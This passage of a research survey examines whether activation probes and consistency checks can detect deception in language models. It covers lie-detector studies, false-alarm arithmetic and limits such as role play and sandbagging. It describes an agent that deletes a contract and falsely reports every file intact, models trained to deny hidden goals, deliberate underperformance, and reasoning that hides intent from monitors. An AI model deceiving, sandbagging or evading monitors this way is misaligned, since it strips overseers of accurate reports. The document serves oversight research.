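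The disagreement score's gain over predictive entropy, a better baseline, was much smaller: 0.025, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and anyone who can see those probabilities can compute it without a probe.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, but in the worst case 36% of the answers that had been correct became wrong. This damage is also a concern for monitoring, because the probe's disagreements with correct answers would cause false alarms, which can outnumber true alarms when errors are rare.

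In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that a probe had the right answer in 73% of the cases where gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model, answered wrongly. They warn against concluding from such results that the model had the answer and failed to pass it on. In their example, the model's output scores for two possible answers are 0 and −2 when the first is right, and 0 and −1 when the second is right. The model always chooses the first answer because its score is always higher. However, the second score always reveals which answer is right, so no information was lost on the way to the output.

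They checked this on Pythia-1.4B, a small research model. On 193 wrong answers, a decoder that used the final activations was right 14% of the time, and one that used only the output scores was right 18% of the time. The comparison is small, with 20 training examples per answer, but it agrees with the entropy result. For mistakes of this kind, the output scores alone may provide much of a monitor's evidence.

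Larger models may also spread their information differently. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which objects move between boxes. Probes did not recover the contents of all boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token. A monitor that reads only that token, as many truth probes do, could miss facts that the model represents elsewhere or computes only when a question requires them.

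### Whether these signals are beliefs

Contradictory readings suggest that a language model is being irrational if it has beliefs, but if it has none, they may be no stranger than a disagreement between two dictionaries. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the rules of rationality do not apply to it.

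Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of such a model are good or bad according to how well they help it predict text, so a false representation that improved prediction would not be defective. If people then train the model further by rewarding truthful answers, truth becomes part of what its internal states are for, and some of them can become beliefs that ought to be coherent.

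Both steps of the argument are open to challenge. Levinstein and Herrmann reject arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and consider the question largely empirical. They point out that a system often has to track the truth to achieve some other goal, and predicting text could be such a goal. The second step depends on what training rewards. Burns and colleagues note that human raters may fail to detect errors, in which case training favours answers that look true.

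Two experiments from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a guessing game in which the model secretly picks one of ten numbers or things and answers yes/no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which item it had picked. GPT-4o's pick changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things, and for every model, almost all games included at least one change. GPT-4o's yes/no answers never contradicted each other, so they did not reveal the changes.

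Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weak models were much less predictable and also changed their decisions when the same choice was framed as a bet instead of a threshold.

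The results are compatible because the tasks differ. The guessing game provides no evidence about which item is right, and the model never writes down its pick, so it may never have made a lasting choice. In Smolin and Wilder's cases, the model can recompute the same estimate from the same text each time. The models also differ in age, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and being older than GPT-5.6 Terra, Smolin and Wilder's strongest model. Neither study examined activations, so neither shows that a probe would find the state that explains the behaviour.

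A monitor can work without settling whether a language model has beliefs. The arm probe did not read a belief, yet the arm rule could still expose a missed person. The monitor needs a reading that tracks the intended fact, changes little when irrelevant text changes, and has a known rate of contradictions on ordinary, correct outputs. Engineers can measure all three properties.

The experiments do affect which rules make sense, however. A rule that assumes an unwritten choice will last through a conversation would raise false alarms in most of Luo and colleagues' games, unless the model first writes the choice down. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in its stated probabilities depended on the preceding reasoning text. A monitor should therefore take its readings from the same run as the answer it checks, because another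 run may have reached a different estimate.

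## Whether consistency checks could reveal deception in language models

Deception here means trying to make someone believe what the model represents as false. Suppose an AI agent asked to tidy a company's shared folder deletes the only copy of a contract, then reports that every document is still there. The report is deceptive if the agent's activations represent the contract as gone and it writes the report to keep the company from finding out. If the agent failed to notice the deletion, the report is a mistake.

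Deception and lying overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent that writes a villain's dialogue produces false sentences without trying to mislead anyone. An agent can also deceive without stating anything false, for example by listing files it moved but omitting the contract. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, so a model can conceal a great deal without triggering it.

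Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a further distinction from research on animals. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead on instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues are most concerned with deception like the poker player's, which they call strategic deception. Developers can find and correct a habit such as flattery with ordinary tests, but a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it is being tested.

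### Four possible mismatches

In the folder example, a monitor could look for a mismatch in four places. The rules and numbers in the table are invented.

| Check | Rule | What breaks it | Innocent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement check | If the model asserts something, the truth probe rates it as probably true | The agent writes "every document is still there", and the probe gives that sentence 0.1 | The agent is writing a story in which a character lies |
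| Signal check | The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to about 1 | "The contract is gone" and "the contract is not gone" both get 0.8 | Two emails disagree about the contract, and the agent has not settled on either |
| Reasoning check | If "hide from the user" is active, the written reasoning mentions hiding something | The concept is active, but the reasoning discusses only folder names | The agent has just read an email in which an employee hides a loss |
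| Task check | Concepts that the task gives no reason for stay inactive | "Concealment" stays active while the agent sorts invoices | The folder contains a fraud investigation or plans for a surprise party |

The statement check is the most similar to the arm rule, because it compares an internal reading with the output. It fails on role play and quotation as easily as on fiction. If the agent writes "the supplier claimed that the goods had arrived", the sentence can be true even if the supplier's claim is false. Engineers could limit the rule to assertions the model makes to the user in its own voice, but the monitor would then need another detector to identify those assertions, and that detector would make errors too.

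The task check has a different weakness, because it needs a list of the concepts each task justifies, and open-ended work has no such list. A "concealment" detector might also respond to hidden files, which are an ordinary feature of computers.

### Deception without an internal contradiction

The representations behind a well-planned deception can be consistent with one another. The agent may represent the contract as gone, the company as unaware of this, and a reassuring report as the way to keep it unaware, all of which can be true at once. A good truth probe would give "the contract is gone" 0.9 and its negation 0.1, so the signal check would raise no alarm, however many related statements it compared. Deception necessarily creates a conflict only between the internal readings and something else, such as the agent's statement, its written reasoning or its task.

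A model can avoid even those conflicts. The statement check has no claim to test if the report doesn't mention missing documents. If the reasoning openly describes the plan, the reasoning check finds no conflict, although anyone who reads the text will then see the deception.

The usual reply is that the agent must still represent the truth to hide it, because it has to keep track of what to leave out to keep the contract out of its report. If that is right, a truth probe should be able to recover the fact while the agent writes the opposite.

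Censored language models offer some support. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models retain much of the suppressed knowledge. Across ten answers per question, one of them stated 26% of the relevant facts. After further training on honesty data unrelated to the censored subjects, it stated 73%.

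Casademunt and colleagues then trained probes on pairs of identical statements, one following a request for accurate information and the other a request for inaccurate information. These probes also distinguished many false answers on censored subjects from true ones. For one model, they did nearly as well as asking the model to grade its own answers, but for the other they did worse. The researchers chose the wording of the requests partly by how well the probes did on a small set of censored questions, so the test was not completely blind.

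*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault. Both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one and a lie for the other. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only this text could not have told them apart. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

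These results show that models can keep a readable trace of the truth while they state a falsehood. They do not show that this always happens, and there are at least three ways in which a false statement can come about with no hidden truth behind it:

- The statement may be a reflex, as with the model that answers Alice wrongly.
- The prompt may have changed what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, which they take as a sign that its belief had changed.
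- The model may have no access to the truth about itself. Hopkins and colleagues describe models that choose a wrong answer because a star marks it and then justify the choice from the content of the question. The process that writes the explanation may have no information about the effect of the star.

None of these is deception in the sense used here, so they do not refute the reply. A stronger objection is that a detector may be unable to read the deception even if the model represents the truth. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one results from a general search for good moves. Similarly, a model might deceive in many situations without any internal feature common to all of them. Angelou and Smith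 (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that researchers first need to work out how a description of intent, such as "deceiving", relates to the mechanisms inside a model.

This difficulty affects some of the four checks more than others. The statement check needs only a reading of whether the contract is gone, but the reasoning and task checks need a detector for something like concealment. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), SAE features labeled as deception failed on clear cases of strategic lying. Either the automatic labels were wrong or the deception was spread over computations that no single feature captured, and both possibilities undermine a rule that relies on such a feature.

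### How well deception probes have worked

Most of the direct evidence comes from probes that give a single score for lying or deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on simple facts that followed a prompt asking for honesty or deception. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

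Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Did you lie?*, reports that the published code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the method scores whole responses. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Since the probe's scores were the same, the correction must have raised the threshold, so the original threshold had flagged more than 1% of the honest responses used to set it.

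A second problem is that the test models may not have been lying. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to represent it as green, or may repeat the sentence automatically. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, the detectors performed near chance in many settings. Without evidence of what the models believed, it is hard to tell whether the detectors failed or there were no lies to detect.

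Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms that reveal the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One type believes the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it answers that it has no information.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors, all with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Guessing scores 0.5.

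| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the detectors still flagged only 1% of honest answers in these tests, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 means they caught about 71% of lies, 0.65 means 31% and 0.52 means 5%. The two probes had AUROCs of 0.75 on the trained lies, so their scores separated lies from honest answers better than those thresholds did. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the tested model's belief.

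The probes missed most of the lies, even though the truth was available to these models, which wrote it down before denying it. The signal may have been weak, or the probes may have been poor. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation, since their probes worked very well on hidden goals of the same kind. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Their most flexible probe is a small network that reads six layers and every token in the last exchange, whereas a typical linear probe reads one layer.

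Their method for monitoring agents can also be used when the agent has volunteered no statement to check. After each action, the monitor adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "No" and records the probe's score for falsehood, then does the same with "Yes". The monitor's score is the "No" score minus the "Yes" score. In invented numbers, 0.8 for "No" and 0.3 for "Yes" give 0.5, which suggests that the denial would be a lie. The subtraction also removes some false alarms. For example, if the agent is working on a crime novel and both answers score 0.8, the difference is 0.

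Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task alongside the user's. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gain in accuracy is small, and the probes' main advantage is that they take far less compute to run. Because the agents were given the secret task, the test does not show that the probes would detect a plan an agent formed by itself.

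*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split deceptive responses into those the researchers had instructed the model to give and those it gave spontaneously. The detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished spontaneous deception from truthful responses. This gap appeared in both models tested, and training the detector on the model's own responses did not close it. In ordinary use, a monitor would mostly have to catch spontaneous deception.

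A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive runs when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If errors are independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless turns.

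This test also provides limited evidence about hidden intent. Gemini had produced the runs, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the record. The probe therefore detected deception that GLM could recognize in the text, without access to what Gemini represented as true.

None of these deception studies evaluated written rules over several named concepts. Each trained a detector for lying or deception and applied a threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues' subtraction comes closest to a consistency rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues used explicit rules over activations, but to find misuse. The four checks are therefore untested as a system, and the evidence covers only the detectors they would need.

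### What else can set off a deception probe

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight linear probes from earlier work on role play. Three language models played 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, the researchers collected one answer in character and one from the model's ordinary assistant persona.

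In this form the test is too easy. The false answers always follow a persona prompt and the true ones never do, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, and many probes then failed.

To find out what the probes detected, they built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the model is told to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to detect instruction-following instead of truth will score 11 higher. In the other two tests, truth conflicts with the probability the model assigns to an answer and with a character's beliefs. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

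A probe that can't distinguish obedience from truth would be a poor basis for the statement check. It could flag a model that honestly refuses an instruction and miss one that lies because it was instructed to. The problem may be fixable, since von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests.

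Whether a monitor should flag role play depends on the definition of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer in the role of a flat-earther as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it, because the user sees the same false content either way. Under the definition used in this report, role play is not deception if everyone understands that it is role play. A study's false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study labelled fiction and role play.

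Models may also recognize a test scenario as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini prompts from a widely used honesty benchmark, one of which casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini answered as if writing a story and described its own posture. When the researchers asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector that scores well on these prompts may have learned to detect role-play rather than deception.

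Labels for deception are uncertain even in careful work. Hopkins and colleagues recorded a model's answers to neutral questions, then pressured it and looked for contradictions. When a second model with full information reviewed the labels, about 25% changed. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on false denials of one ability helped to detect deliberately bad chess, while training on factual lies did not help with role play. The detectors seem to have learned surface features of each kind of lie.

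Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues describe an even simpler shortcut in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Their classifiers used embeddings of the text, without access to activations. They caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model was writing.

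Follow-up questions can also set off a monitor when there is no deception, because some models confess to things they have not done. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Anyone using a monitor that compares internal readings with such confessions needs to know how reliably the model reports its own behaviour.

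### Why reading the text may not be enough

Given these problems, reading what the model writes would be simpler, and the result for the judge with access to written reasoning suggests that this works well as long as the reasoning is informative. However, written reasoning is becoming less reliably informative. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

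Outputs can also be uninformative, because a model might sandbag without saying so. Cooney and colleagues trained one type of model organism to make plausible mistakes on maths questions in English. Such mistakes look much like honest failures, so a monitor that checks only the output has little evidence to distinguish the two.

The reasoning check compares concepts with text, so it becomes less useful as models write less. Every active concept missing from the text would count as a mismatch, and short reasoning leaves out nearly all of them. If a model sandbags, the statement check has no false statement to examine unless the monitor elicits one, for example with the question "Did you do this task as well as you could?" The task check could in principle flag an intention to hold back, but it would need a detector for that intention that works on cases unlike its training examples. Sandbagging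 was the kind of lie that the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues could barely recognize after training on other kinds.

Training can also weaken the signals that detectors use, a risk that Cundy and Gleave (2025) examine in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive and that a detector catches 95% of those and flags 1% of honest conversations. The share of alarms that are real is

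πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of deceptive conversations, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. The table applies this to a million conversations, 100 of them deceptive. In the last two rows, the monitor raises an alarm only if two such detectors agree, and they catch deceptive cases independently.

| Monitor | Deceptive cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
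| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two detectors, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

A second detector can help a lot, but it adds little if it often makes the same errors as the first. The four checks would probably share many false alarms, because the same material can trigger several of them. A story about a con artist, for example, could trigger the statement check through its dialogue and activate the concealment concept in two of the others. Probes on the same layers can also fail together, for the same reasons as in image networks with a shared backbone. Engineers would have to measure how often false alarms overlap on honest conversations before treating two alarms as separate evidence.

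Current detectors are further from this goal than the example. Hollinsworth and colleagues report 94% recall and a 3% false positive rate for hidden goals, which would make only 0.3% of alarms real at the same base rate. For half of a single detector's alarms to be real at 95% recall, it could flag at most about one in 10,500 honest conversations. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 32,000 honest conversations without a false alarm. The sample would also have to contain as much fiction, role play and talk of other people's lies as the conversations the monitor will check in use.

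An alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. If investigators think an answer has a 10% chance of being deceptive, an alarm from the detector in the example raises that to about 91%. This fits the more modest of two hopes that Cooney and colleagues describe, using lie detectors as one tool among many in an audit. They consider the stronger hope, making confident claims about what a model believes, well out of reach for current methods.

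Even a detector whose alarms are 99% false can help choose which conversations to examine next. In the example, it narrows a million conversations to about 10,100 that include 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, so a slower and more expensive check has to cover only 1% of the traffic. That check needs to use more than the conversation's text, or it may dismiss cases where the only evidence was inside the model.
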